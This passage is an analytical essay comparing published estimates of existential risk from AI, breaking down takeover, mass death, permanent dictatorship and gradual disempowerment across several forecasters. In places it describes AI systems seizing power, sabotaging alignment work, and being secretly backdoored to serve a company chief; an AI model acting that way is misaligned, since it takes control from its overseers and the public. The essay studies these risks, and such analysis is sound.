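- **Driving ourselves crazy.** MacAskill worries about extremely partisan AI advisers that reinforce what their users already believe. If billions of people relied on them, societies could lose the ability to notice their own mistakes.
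- **A permanent dystopia.** A dictator could replace the police and the army with AI systems that never disobey.
- **Unwise commitments.** Governments could sign a treaty dividing up the galaxy and have AI enforce it forever, before anyone understood what they were giving away.

A reader asked Christiano how likely the different dystopias were, since the world of *1984* differs enormously from one designed to torture people as efficiently as possible. He did not divide the 15% further.

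### How robust the world is

Ngo gave only 7% to catastrophes from misuse. Apart from the probability he set aside for futures he couldn't classify, he thought he differed from Christiano mainly in being more skeptical of existential risks other than takeover. He considered the world "really robust" and thought it would take active effort to derail it.

Christiano replied that the world was reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures that have "no outer feedback loop keeping things on the rails". He didn't explain the feedback loop, but plagues and dictatorships illustrate the idea. When a plague spreads, people see others dying, avoid each other and look for a cure. Even if these responses fail almost everywhere, people on a remote island might survive and eventually resettle the world.

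A badly governed country also gets feedback from outside when it loses a war or falls behind its neighbors, but a worldwide dictatorship would have no neighbors to provide that feedback. The other failures on Christiano's list are similarly hard to correct. People who have gone crazy would need good judgment to notice it, and people who regret a binding commitment may have no way to undo it.

Ngo agreed with all of this but didn't publish new figures. He may not have needed to, since a future in which people slowly lose their collective judgment could easily fall within the 33% he had already allotted.

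His point about active effort is a better argument against accidents than against dictatorship, because a would-be dictator would make that effort. The end of past dictatorships is not very reassuring either. They often ended because the dictator died, the army changed sides or a foreign power invaded, and with AI, a dictatorship might no longer end in any of these ways.

### The case for a much higher number

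One reader of Christiano's breakdown put the chance of a ruined future at 80–90%, almost twice Christiano's figure. The reader appears to have been Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography who has long written about AI safety. The reader gave no reasons in the comment, but Dai has explained elsewhere why he is pessimistic even about futures without a takeover.

In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a page of brief posts, Dai argues that people probably can't reduce all of these risks to an acceptable level without a long pause in AI development, perhaps of several decades. He gives three examples. Treating AI systems well may require understanding consciousness, a notoriously hard problem. Advanced AI may push so strongly toward concentrated power that there is no good solution. Defending people against AI-powered manipulation may require progress in metaphilosophy, the study of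 what philosophical reasoning is and how to tell when it is working.

Metaphilosophy is relevant to manipulation because people are poor judges of philosophical arguments. Dai points out that humans who start out confused can find several incompatible philosophies highly plausible, depending on which ideas they encounter. If developers trained AI to give answers that people found plausible, they might make it very persuasive without making it right. He imagines people desperately trying to evaluate complex theories from a superintelligent AI that may or may not be good at philosophy.

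In Forethought's podcast interview *Could AI help solve philosophy*, Dai discussed whether the wisdom of leading AI systems will inevitably lag behind their abilities in coding, mathematics and science. If it does, people might gain the power to make permanent decisions before they have any reliable advice about which ones to make. This could lead to the kind of unwise commitments that Christiano had in mind.

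Dai also thinks advanced AI makes totalitarianism more likely. He says his parents definitely lived under it and he arguably has too. He supports a pause partly to allow more time to prevent totalitarianism.

His number is easier to understand given his belief that a nearly ideal future requires people to solve several problems, all of them correctly. If there are three problems and people have an independent 50% chance of solving each, the chance of solving all three is only 12.5%. In an exchange with MacAskill, Dai used a formula to show how this affects the value of a pause. He suggested comparing f(x) = 1 − 1/2^(1 + x/10) with the same function raised to the fourth power. If x is the length of the pause in years and f(x) is the chance of solving one problem, the results are:

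| Length of pause | Chance of solving one problem | Chance of solving all four |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 6% |
| 10 years | 75% | 32% |
| 20 years | 88% | 59% |
| 30 years | 94% | 77% |

Each decade of a pause helps less than the one before for one problem, but for four others the second decade helps slightly more than the first. MacAskill, by contrast, thought that pauses in general have diminishing returns. He argued that stretching a burst of rapid AI self-improvement from six months to a year would be worth more than stretching it from ten years to twenty, and would be much easier to achieve.

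Dai's formula is an illustration, not an estimate, and it assumes that the problems are independent. If a society wise enough to solve one would probably solve the others too, the chance of solving all four without a pause could be much closer to 50% than to 6%. Falling short of an ideal future is also much less serious than ruining the future. For example, people might never fully understand AI consciousness but still treat AI systems well enough to keep most of the future's value. The argument makes it plausible that something will go wrong, but an 80–90% chance of existential catastrophe requires most of these failures to be permanent and very harmful.

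A pause might not help much either. One reader replied that people have been trying for centuries to solve some of these problems, such as how to ensure that those acting on someone else's behalf serve that person's interests.

### A dictator with nothing to fear

Alexander is less worried about dictatorship, though he sees why people would attempt it. He writes in *My AI Opinions* that as a company approaches superintelligence, its leaders will be tempted to align the AI to themselves and disempower everyone else, as will the government that controls the company or a faction within that government. He adds that those about to lose the race might be tempted to launch a nuclear attack on the likely winner.

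Alexander can't construct a coherent, detailed scenario for a corporate coup. The chief executive would need help from members of the alignment team and from security staff who ought to notice unauthorized changes to the AI's values. He compares this to a hospital's chief executive persuading doctors to kill his political enemies through deliberate medical errors. A government coup seems scarier to him, but he thinks the public, at least in the US, would have many chances to find out and prevent it.

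The hospital comparison works only while a company needs many human employees. If AI systems do most of the training and security work, a chief executive might need very few accomplices. The comparison also doesn't address the risk of a pre-emptive nuclear strike, which doesn't require a secret plot. A government that already has the weapons only has to believe that it is about to lose forever, and Alexander gives no similar argument for why it would hold back.

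Alexander also argues that things would probably go fine even after most successful coups. Many dictators are brutal because they fear losing power or need to take wealth from others. In a world of plenty, a dictator with no rivals to fear would gain only enjoyment from cruelty, and Alexander doubts that many people would enjoy it enough. Once humans had settled other star systems, most people would also live too far away for the dictator to control, since orders can't travel faster than light.

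Cruelty can have motives other than sadism. Inquisitors tortured heretics partly because they believed it would save souls, and a secure ruler with similar beliefs could go on punishing people forever. A dictator might also not care about animals or digital minds, and let enormous numbers of them suffer. And people who seize control of the world are unlikely to be typical, so we can't assume they won't be sadists just because most people aren't.

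*Human takeover might be worse than AI takeover* argues that humans evolved in conditions that often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and that they still often benefit from behaving badly. It adds that developers can try to avoid rewarding such behavior in AI, and that current models are already nicer, more patient and more honest than people. An AI that seizes power has probably not turned out as its developers hoped, which makes the comparison less favorable to AI. But humans who seize power are also unlikely to be typical, since the kindest people are unlikely to attempt a coup.

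The speed of light might not limit a dictator's reach much. A dictator on Earth couldn't personally govern a planet a thousand light-years away, but could send loyal AI systems with the first settlers.

Many people would consider a permanent dictatorship a catastrophe even if the dictator were kind, because nobody else could ever change course. Christiano counts every AI takeover as ruin for much the same reason, and by that standard a kind but permanent dictator would also ruin the future.

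Alexander's 30% for other permanent losses includes only regimes with "abhorrent values", so a permanent dictatorship he considers acceptable would fall within the 56% of futures with no such loss. If such dictatorships made up 10 of those 56 points, counting them as catastrophes would raise his total from 44% to 54%.

How long a dictatorship lasts also matters. The commenter who came up with the "Cyber-Caligula" example thought rule by a small group was far more likely than rule by one person, and less likely to become insane. An oligarchy might therefore be less cruel, but it could also last longer because it would not depend on one person's state of mind.

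### Neglected, or just harder to influence

One reader was surprised that Christiano put the risk of people "going crazy" roughly level with the risk of takeover. The reader suggested that if Christiano was right, working on the problem could be a great opportunity because so few people were doing it. The comparison slightly misreads Christiano's 15%, which also covers permanent dystopias and unwise commitments, so his figure for people going crazy must be lower.

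Another reader thought the risk would probably be considerably harder to influence than takeover, because it would come later, when people already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labor. Work done by a few researchers today might then make little difference, since AI systems could do the same work in an afternoon.

This is a good argument if people can rely on the AI's work, but Dai doubts that they will be able to judge it. If he is right, a million AI philosophers could make things worse by producing persuasive mistakes. Some of the dangers could also come long before superintelligence, such as a company secretly training an AI to be loyal to its chief executive. MacAskill suggests checking models for such backdoors and getting agreement that AI systems should follow the law. He also wants developers to prepare AI to start working on these problems months earlier than it otherwise would.

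Dai has a different reason for favoring neglected problems. Dai calls a problem legible if company leaders and policymakers can easily understand it, and illegible otherwise. These decision-makers are unlikely to deploy an AI while a legible problem remains unsolved, but they may well deploy one despite an illegible problem. Solving a legible problem could therefore do harm by bringing deployment forward while illegible problems remain. Dai thinks philosophers could help most by explaining the illegible problems to AI researchers and decision-makers, since solving them directly is very hard.

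But he also fears that a movement devoted to these risks could backfire. People whose careers and status depended on having solutions might become overconfident in them, which would make it harder to build support for a pause.

*It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026) points out that measures against one risk can make another worse. Letting only governments and trusted companies use the most powerful models makes it harder for a terrorist to design a disease, but concentrates power. Spreading AI more widely has the opposite effects.

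Alexander's optimism about biological weapons depends partly on this kind of restriction. He expects companies to train their closed models heavily not to help make such weapons. He also expects governments to ban open-source AI after the first frightening disaster, unless it has already become too expensive. Such a ban could reduce Christiano's 9% and raise his 15%.

### The 2026 survey of AI safety leaders

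By 2026, many people in the field thought AI-enabled dictatorship deserved more attention. In February, the organizers of that year's Summit on Existential Security surveyed attendees, whom they described as leaders and key thinkers in existential risk and AI safety. They published the answers of the 59 people who agreed to share them.

Respondents rated whether various risks should get more or fewer resources, on a scale from −2 ("much less") to +2 ("much more"). AI-enabled human takeover, such as a permanent authoritarian state, got the highest average, at +0.78, and 43 of 59 respondents wanted it to get more resources. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. This negative score came mostly from respondents who expected AGI after 2032. Those who expected it sooner leaned toward more resources. Attendees also wrote memos for the event, and many agreed that authoritarian lock-in and other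 risks from aligned AI could be as important as alignment.

The ratings measure where people would put the next dollar, not which risk they consider larger. Someone who thinks AI takeover is three times as likely as dictatorship might still want to move money to preventing dictatorship because hardly anyone works on it. One critic added that some respondents probably imagined dividing a fixed budget, while others voted for more funding for everything.

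The critic also thought the organizers had invited people who largely shared one set of views, which represented perhaps 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. Several widely read memos on the organizers' reading list had promoted work on AI-enabled human takeover. An organizer agreed that this could have had some effect, but said many attendees had probably answered before reading the memos.

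The organizers also asked for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment" before 2100. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%.

These figures can't settle the dispute between Ngo and Christiano. The organizers combined extinction with disempowerment, which lost most of the information that a breakdown by outcome would have given. One respondent put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not make the future bad. Another did not count a future as disempowerment if humans' carefully considered preferences still had a major influence on it. Someone else pointed out that most people today already have little control over how they spend their time.

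The question also didn't mention AI as the cause or make clear whether a dictatorship counted. If one person rules everyone else forever, most humans have lost their power, but humanity as a species may not have. Some of the leaders who most wanted to prevent a permanent dictatorship may therefore have left it out of their probability.

### The border with takeover

Suppose that AI systems run the economy and every government. People are comfortable, but the AI systems are partly misaligned and want most of the universe for themselves, so they never let humans leave the solar system. This future permanently limits humanity's potential, but people who publish breakdowns would classify it differently:

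| Author | Where this future belongs |
|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover |
| Greenblatt | AI takeover if the systems seized power, but not if they gained it through trade and kept their promises |
| Alexander | The 30% for other permanent losses, along with dictatorship and nuclear war |
| Ngo | AI takeover, or the 33% for futures that fit no category |

A gradual loss of control is even harder to classify. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state without any sudden takeover. Voting and consumer choice would have less effect as AI replaced human work and thinking. Institutions that no longer depended on human workers might also have less reason to serve people.

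Christiano would call it a takeover if AI systems that cared little about people ended up governing. He would count it in his 15% if the systems faithfully served a few companies that cared little about people, though an ordinary citizen might not be able to tell the difference.

One commenter thinks such a gradual decline is unlikely because it requires AI to remain slightly misaligned for a long time, even while AI systems are helping to improve alignment. The commenter expects that, quite quickly, either the AI systems will sabotage this work and seize power, or the work will succeed and they will do almost exactly what their owners want. There would then be fewer borderline cases, though most people could still end up powerless if the owners were a small group.

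The apparent size of the non-takeover risk can depend greatly on which outcomes an author counts. Christiano and Alexander both seem to put it at 24%, but Christiano's figure (9% plus 15%) excludes every takeover, while Alexander's includes takeovers in which the AI systems let people live. If Christiano counted roughly the same outcomes as Alexander, takeovers that most people survive would add about 11 points to his figure, raising it to 35%.

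## What one headline number hides

The published breakdowns rarely cover the same outcomes. In the table below, all figures are percentages, an asterisk marks a number calculated from the author's figures, and a blank cell means the author gave no figure.

| | AI takeover | Most humans die | Extinction | Other ruin | Total ruin | Unassigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano, 2023 | 22 | 20 | | 24* | 46 | |
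| Ngo, 2023 | 24 | | 15–20 | 7* | 31 | 33 |
| Alexander, 2026 | | | 20 | 24* | 44* | |
| Levin, 2026 | | 29–37* | up to 29* | | | |
| Matthew Adelstein | 2.6 | | | about 8 | about 11* | |
| Vitalik Buterin, 2025 | | | at least 9, by 2050 | | 12 | |
| A reader of Christiano's breakdown | | | 10, by 2050 | | 60 | |

"Other ruin" means existential catastrophes outside the author's takeover figure. For Alexander, who gave no takeover figure, it means every existential catastrophe except AI eliminating humanity. "Unassigned" means a residual category like Ngo's, and it excludes the 54% of futures that Christiano didn't count as ruined.

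Soares and Greenblatt are missing because their probabilities are conditional. Soares never said how likely each of his four scenarios was, and in his notes Greenblatt estimated only what happens after a takeover.

Most well-known p(doom) figures can't go in the table either. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and founded the AI Futures Project, has said 70–80%, and the AI researcher Andrew Critch has said 85%, but people usually quote these numbers without saying which outcome they refer to. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or humanity's loss of control over society.

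### One person, three answers

In 2023, Christiano could truthfully have given his p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46%, depending on whether he took "doom" to mean most humans dying, an AI takeover or a ruined future.

One public list of p(doom) estimates gives 50% for Christiano and 20% for Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist. This makes Christiano look two and a half times as worried. If the list had used his estimate for takeover, the two would have looked about equally worried. A footnote mentions Christiano's other estimates, but it describes his 20% estimate for most humans dying as the chance of human extinction.

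Some phrases combine several outcomes. Benthall (2026) takes its title, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, from a phrase used by the AI researcher Samuel Marks. Benthall found the phrase grimly funny and asked what could be similarly bad. Christiano's breakdown has several candidates, such as a permanent dystopia, and including them more than doubles his total. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers also gave a single estimate for extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years. The median was 5% and the mean was 14.4%, but these averages don't show how many respondents were thinking mainly of deaths.

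A breakdown by outcome would still hide some differences. Geoffrey Hinton's estimate is 10–20% after taking other people's opinions into account, but his own impression is above 50%. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked on AI safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the UK government's AI safety institute, gives 50%, assuming somebody builds superintelligence.

### Similar totals, different futures

Christiano's 46% and Alexander's 44% are close, but Alexander assigns almost twice the probability to AI killing nearly everyone. He gives a 20% chance that AI eliminates humanity, while Christiano gives an 11% chance of a takeover that kills most people. The other 9 points of mass death in Christiano's breakdown come from causes such as war and terrorism, which Alexander includes in his 24% for other losses.

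The totals also cover different periods. Christiano stops counting ten years after powerful AI is built, while Alexander has no end date and gives an even chance that the gap between AGI and the point of no return will last more than ten years. If half of the disasters Alexander counts came more than ten years after AGI, his total for the first ten years would be about 22%, less than half of Christiano's. His total for Christiano's period is probably higher, because that period begins later, with a more capable AI than Alexander's AGI.

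The share of ruin that comes from takeover varies even more. It is 48% for Christiano (22 of 46 points) and 77% for Ngo (24 of 31). If a technical breakthrough made AI takeover impossible and changed nothing else, Ngo's total would fall from 31% to 7%, leaving aside the futures he couldn't classify.

If AI could never take over, Christiano's total of 46% would fall by less than the 22 points he gives to takeover, because some of the futures saved from it would go wrong in another way. Out of 100 futures, his breakdown has 78 without a takeover, and 24 of those (31%) end in ruin. If the same share of the other 22 ended in ruin, that would add about 7, for a total of 31%, which matches Ngo's total with takeover included.

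Liron Shapira, who hosts a podcast of debates about AI risk, gives a headline figure close to Christiano's for a much worse outcome. He told a guest that his p(doom), the chance that people would "literally just all be gone and dead" by 2050, was about 50%. Christiano's breakdown allows at most a 20% chance of extinction within ten years of powerful AI.

### Who is more worried

The choice of outcome can also change which of two people looks more pessimistic. Ngo's stated p(doom) is 31% and Alexander's is 20%, but Alexander's figure leaves out the 24 points he gives to other losses. Including them puts him at 44% on total ruin, compared with Ngo's 31%. On extinction alone, Alexander's 20% is at the top of Ngo's range of 15–20%. Ngo would match Alexander on total ruin if 13 of Ngo's 33 unassigned points turned out to be catastrophes.

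Christiano and Ngo also rank differently depending on the outcome. Christiano's estimate is 15 points higher for total ruin, while Ngo's is 2 points higher for takeover. A 2-point difference is meaningless with estimates this rough, so it is more accurate to say that they agree about takeover and disagree about everything else, which is roughly how Ngo saw it.

The clearest reversal is between Shapira and the reader in the last row of the table. The reader has a higher p(doom), 60% compared with Shapira's 50%, but gives only a 10% chance that humans will be extinct by 2050. Shapira's estimate for extinction by that date is five times as high. The headline numbers would be little help to someone deciding which of them to ask for advice about the next 25 years.

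### Buterin's two numbers

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, told Shapira in August 2025 that his p(doom) was about 12%. He also gave at least a 9% chance of human extinction by 2050. If his p(doom) includes all of that 9%, then extinction by 2050 makes up at least 75% of it. That leaves no more than 3 percentage points for later extinctions, permanent dictatorships and takeovers that people survive.

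The reader who made this calculation thought 75% was much too high, and compared it with other people's estimates. Here is extinction as a share of total ruin for everyone in the table who gave enough figures:

| | Extinction as a share of total ruin |
|---|---|
| Buterin | at least 75% |
| Ngo | 48–65% |
| Alexander | 45% |
| Christiano | at most 43% |
| The reader | 17% |

The estimates cover different periods. Buterin's and the reader's extinction figures end in 2050, but their p(doom) figures have no end date. Both of Christiano's figures cover the ten years after powerful AI. If powerful AI arrived in 2045 and killed everyone nine years later, Christiano's extinction figure would cover it, but it would come too late for Buterin's 9%. Adjusting for this would make Christiano's share even lower.

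An early arrival would have the opposite effect. If powerful AI came in 2030, it would have twenty years to kill everyone before Buterin's deadline, twice as long as Christiano's estimate covers. Even if all 20 points of mass death in Christiano's breakdown were extinctions, and every catastrophe after the first ten years were an extinction too, those later catastrophes would have to add 58 points for extinction to make up 75% of the new total. Only 54 points are left, so the dates alone can't explain the difference.

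A likelier explanation is that Buterin uses "doom" more narrowly. Alexander's 20% for AI eliminating humanity is 100% of his stated p(doom) of 20%, but only 45% of his total for permanent losses. The share changes with the definition of doom, even though his beliefs about the future stay the same. Buterin's 75% may therefore reflect which futures he calls doom more than how deadly he expects AI to be.

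The reader suspected that on reflection Buterin would keep roughly the same figure for extinction and raise his p(doom). Extinction makes up at most 43% of ruin in Christiano's breakdown. At that share, a 9% chance of extinction would imply a 21% chance of ruin overall. If extinction made up only 17% of ruin, as in the reader's own breakdown, the overall chance would be 53%. Buterin and the reader nearly agree on the chance that everyone will be dead by 2050 (at least 9% for Buterin and 10% for the reader), even though their p(doom) figures differ fivefold.

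### Adelstein's 2.6%

Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, published his estimates in a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He put his p(doom) at 2.6%, which he defined as the chance of misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone. He reached it by multiplying the chances that each of five possible safeguards would fail:

| Safeguard | Chance that it fails |
|---|---|
| Nobody builds superintelligent agents | 90% |
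| Ordinary training produces AI that is aligned well enough | 30% |
| Researchers solve alignment some other way | 30% |
| A near miss leads people to shut the AI down | 40% |
| The AI is unable to kill or disempower everyone | 80% |

Each figure is conditional on the safeguards above it having failed. The product of the figures is 0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 2.6%.

Adelstein also thought there was a larger chance, perhaps 8%, that AI would be used to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways in the near future. Adding this to his p(doom) gives about 11%, so his p(doom) is only about a quarter of the total risk he estimated.

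The smaller part still became the headline of Doom Debates' *His P(Doom) Is Only 2.6%* (2026), a podcast episode in which Shapira challenged Adelstein's chain of probabilities. Shapira suggested that Adelstein might have fallen into the multiple stage fallacy, in which someone splits an event into many steps, gives each a moderate probability and ends up with an unreasonably small product.

This is a serious objection to the 2.6%, but it affects the total less. If Adelstein had given ordinary training a 50% chance of producing well-enough aligned AI, instead of 70%, the 2.6% would have risen to 4.3% and the total to about 12%. Even if the chain understated the risk from misaligned AI by a factor of three, the total would be about 16%. Anyone arguing that Adelstein was far too optimistic overall would also have to challenge the 8%, for which he gave no calculation.

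Adelstein's total of 11% is close to Buterin's 12%, but at least 9 of Buterin's 12 points are for extinction, while Adelstein never separated death from disempowerment. Adelstein also thought humanity was likely to lose more value through futures that were merely much worse than they could have been. He gave no probability for these futures, and many people wouldn't call them doom, so neither of his numbers includes the threat he considered more pressing.

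### Very low numbers

Someone who gives a low chance of extinction may give a much higher chance of other disasters. The economist Noah Smith had told Shapira that his p(doom), meaning the risk of total extinction, was 0.1%. When Shapira asked again a couple of months later, Smith said that his figure for the collapse of civilization might have been 1%, higher than for extinction because it is hard to kill off humans entirely. He also said his p(doom) had since risen. He expected AI to go from chatbot to genie to god, and thought a genie was more dangerous than a god.

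A similar question came up about Joshua Achiam, who worked on OpenAI's mission and safety. A commenter on LessWrong understood him to believe that there was about a one in a million chance of misaligned AGI killing all humans by 2032. The commenter could think of several quite different reasons for such a low number:

- AGI might not arrive by 2032.
- AGI might arrive, but only a much more capable AI could take over, and that might come later.
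- Misaligned AI might cause problems without ever taking over.
- AI might take over but leave some people alive.

Someone who accepted only the last reason could expect a takeover that killed billions and still give a one in a million chance of extinction. So the commenter asked Achiam instead for the probability of a violent takeover by misaligned AI if AGI arrived by 2032, where "violent" meant that many people would die or come to harm. The commenter thought a takeover probably wouldn't kill everyone but was very likely to kill billions. This question removes the disagreement about when AGI will arrive and includes disasters with survivors.

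### Whether the split should change priorities

Christiano thinks it matters whether the chance that everyone literally dies is 10%, 50% or 90%, but he says it barely affects what he works on. He hadn't thought deeply about the question, because a world run by AI that doesn't care much about humans seemed pretty bad to him whether or not people survived. Greenblatt's priorities also barely depend on how many people a takeover would kill.

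Their position follows if losing control of the future is much worse than the deaths of everyone alive today. Let the death of all eight billion people count as a loss of 1, and compare a takeover that kills half of them, Greenblatt's average, with one that kills them all:

| Loss from losing the future | Takeover kills half | Takeover kills everyone | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 100% |
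| 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 33% |
| 10 | 10.5 | 11 | 5% |
| 1,000 | 1,000.5 | 1,001 | 0.05% |

People who think about the very long term would use the last row or go beyond it. Benthall describes extinction as putting at risk all human life until the Sun burns out. Even one million years at today's population, with people living to 80, would contain 12,500 lifetimes for each person now alive. The death toll of a takeover is tiny compared with that loss.

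Someone who cares chiefly about people now alive would use the first row, where only the death toll matters. The mathematician Timothy Gowers gives an example of this way of counting in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). Discussing the Mathematical AI Safety Institute, which Jacob Tsimerman founded, he writes that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million.

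That calculation works because he uses "x-risk" to mean only extinction from AI. If mathematicians instead reduced the chance of takeover by 0.1 percentage points, they would save about four million lives by Greenblatt's estimate and eight million by Yudkowsky and Soares's. If they reduced the chance of a permanent dictatorship that killed nobody, they would save no lives, though they might do more for the long-term future.

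The same difference in values changes how Christiano's risks rank. By chance of ruin, takeover ranks first at 22%, then dystopias and similar failures at 15%, then mass death from war and other causes at 9%. By chance of killing most people, takeover still ranks first at 11%, but mass death is second at 9% and the dystopias drop to zero. Someone working to prevent takeovers could carry on under either ranking, which is a good reason for Christiano not to worry much about the split. But a donor choosing between preventing engineered pandemics and preventing dictatorships would need to know which ranking to use.

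It also affects whether people should try to make takeovers less deadly. One reader of Christiano's breakdown guessed that people would survive either because the transition was slow and humans were still useful during it, or because the AI was partially aligned. The reader noted that people seldom discuss partial alignment, and asked how precise alignment had to be to get good results. Halving Christiano's 22% chance of takeover would prevent half of the 880 million deaths expected at Greenblatt's average death toll. Making AI care about people just enough to halve that toll would prevent the same number. The two are equally good to someone who counts only people now alive, but the second is worth almost nothing by comparison to someone in the last row of the table.

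People could disagree in the same way about pausing AI development. About 60 million people, or 0.75% of the world's population, die each year. If advanced AI would prevent nearly all of these deaths, which is a very optimistic assumption, a one-year pause would let about 60 million people die. Someone who counted only people now alive would then want the pause to reduce the chance of takeover by at least 0.75 percentage points if takeovers killed everyone, and by at least 1.5 points if they killed half. Someone who also counted the long-term future would accept a far smaller reduction in either case.

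People who are most concerned about suffering have a different reason to want the split. Two of Christiano's readers asked about futures in which people survive in terrible conditions, and one specifically asked about dystopias that nobody could escape even by dying. Someone who considers such a future worse than extinction would need to know how the survivors would live before finding a lower death toll reassuring. None of the seven people in the first table gave a separate probability for such a future. Soares put the probability of a universe about as bad as physically possible at close to zero, but a few million people could suffer terribly without making the universe as a whole that bad.

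The general public probably cares more about survival than Christiano's priorities would suggest. Axios compared a 10% p(doom) to Boeing's head of safety warning passengers that the next generation of aircraft had a one-in-ten chance of ending in catastrophe. Passengers would take that to mean a crash with few survivors. If most of the 10% were takeovers that left people alive, a closer comparison would be a one-in-ten chance of a hijacking. Few people would board that plane either, but they would want to know which danger they faced.

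## How much weight the figures can bear

People who publish breakdowns usually warn that their figures are rough, and Christiano's answers could range from 33% to 66% on different days. The figures can still be useful, as long as the conclusions people draw from them would hold despite errors of that size.

Some forecasters report their estimates far more precisely than they can know them. *My P(doom) is 17.42%* (2026) gives a risk to the nearest hundredth of a percentage point, but most of the increase from the author's previous estimate came from replacing a method that the author decided had wrongly reduced the risk more than tenfold.

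### Doubling and halving Christiano's figures

Christiano's 2023 breakdown has five exclusive outcomes: a takeover that kills most people (11%), a takeover that most people survive (11%), mass death without a takeover (9%), ruin of some other kind (15%) and none of these (54%). If the true value of each could be anywhere from half to double his figure, the five would have to be rescaled after any change to add up to 100%. For example, doubling the four bad outcomes gives 92 and halving the 54 gives 27, so the chance of ruin becomes 92/119, or 77%.

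The table shows how far each result can move:

| | Christiano's figures | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total ruin | 46% | 18% | 77% |
| AI takeover | 22% | 7% | 53% |
| Most humans die | 20% | 6% | 50% |
| Share of ruined futures that most people survive | 57% | 25% | 84% |
| Share of ruined futures without a takeover | 52% | 21% | 81% |

Two of his conclusions hold up fairly well: most people survive in at least a quarter of the ruined futures, and at least a fifth involve no takeover. Using his chance of mass death as a p(doom) would therefore leave out a large part of the ruin he expects, even if his figures were badly off.

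The test can't show whether takeover is more likely than mass death. Takeovers that kill most people count toward both, so the comparison depends only on the 11% for takeovers that most people survive and the 9% for mass death without a takeover. Halving, keeping or doubling each figure gives nine combinations, and takeover is more likely in only six. The figures also can't show whether ruin is more likely than not.

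The extremes in the table are unlikely, since every figure would have to be wrong at once in the direction that moves the result furthest. But a factor of two may understate the error on subjects that Christiano had thought about only in passing. If the figures could be off by a factor of four, the share of ruined futures that most people survive could be as low as 8%.

Comparisons between people can be tested in the same way. Doubling Adelstein's 2.6% for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone and halving Christiano's 22% for takeover still leaves Adelstein's figure well below Christiano's. Doubling Ngo's 31% and halving Christiano's 46% for total ruin would put Ngo's figure above Christiano's.

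### Guesses and fan fiction

Ngo noticed that many of his numbers were close to Christiano's. He guessed that the similarity mostly showed how little information explicit probabilities carry on this subject, and said he didn't find them very useful. Two people who are very unsure may both say 20% or 30%, even if their reasons differ.

Still, the numbers did pick up their main disagreement, which was about ruin without a takeover (7% for Ngo and 24% for Christiano).

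Hinton gives his own estimate of AI risk, but Axios quotes him as saying that anyone who estimates these probabilities is "really just making a wild guess".

A commenter on Soares's breakdown called this kind of reasoning fan fiction. The commenter was especially annoyed by Soares's estimate of a 90% chance that fewer than 1% of random superintelligent systems would be conscious. Nobody has observed a superintelligence or can objectively measure consciousness, but a 90% probability suggests that Soares could make ten such predictions and be wrong only once.

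Another reader replied that Soares was describing his beliefs so that others could tell how strongly he held them. The commenter still objected that people might one day learn to measure consciousness and prove Soares wrong, and that readers might base their own beliefs on his number even if he labeled it speculation.

A percentage is clearer than a word like "unlikely", which could mean 5% or 40%. Carlsmith (2021) gives the same reason in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* for preferring rough probabilities to phrases like "significant risk". But stating a belief exactly doesn't make it more likely to be true. Twelve people reviewed Carlsmith's report, and their estimates of the risk ranged from 0.00002% to over 77%. Words might have hidden this disagreement, but the estimates are too far apart to all be close to the truth.

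### Futures between good and ruined

The commenter who imagined "Cyber-Caligula" objected instead that "good" and "irreversibly messed up" don't cover every future. If a good future were certain, people should rush toward it. But suppose there is a 10% chance of lasting utopia and a 90% chance of a thousand years under an immortal dictator, after which humanity gets another try. The dictatorship would not be irreversible, but people would still have good reason to slow down and try to improve the odds.

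Christiano's remaining 54% covers everything except irreversible ruin, including bad outcomes that are temporary, so it shouldn't be read as the chance of a good future. If long but temporary dictatorships made up 10 of those 54 points, the chance of a good future would be at most 44%.

Deciding which outcomes count as ruin is harder. *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction* describes a simplified story that its author associates with LessWrong, in which everyone dies if people fail to solve alignment and something close to utopia follows if they succeed. The future then achieves either almost none or almost all of its potential value. The author instead expects something more like the present, with many groups compromising.

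One reason the author gives is that AI may improve gradually, so that weaker systems have made the world more resilient by the time a dangerous one arrives. The author also suggests that AI may be superhuman at mathematics and science but not at everything else, and that trading with AI may be easier than people suppose. The last reason is that alignment may be fairly easy, but humanity may never try to work out its ideal values and put them into practice.

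These reasons are only a quick list, but if middling futures are at all likely, the chance of ruin depends on how much loss a forecaster counts as ruin. Someone who gives 45% to nearly worthless futures and 55% to nearly perfect ones will report a 45% chance of ruin whatever the threshold. Someone who thinks every level of value from 0% to 100% is equally likely will report 50% if ruin means losing more than half of the potential value, and 10% if it means losing more than nine-tenths. Both definitions fit the phrase "most of humanity's potential".

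### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report estimates the chance that misaligned AI causes an existential catastrophe by seeking power before 2070. It concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how power works and outperform the best humans at tasks such as scientific research or persuasion. Carlsmith gives six premises, each with a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true. Here are his figures alongside those of Kokotajlo, the philosopher David Wallace and an anonymous reviewer:

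| Premise | Carlsmith | Kokotajlo | Wallace | Anonymous reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 77% | 10% | 90% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 80% | 50% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 75% | 30% | 80% |
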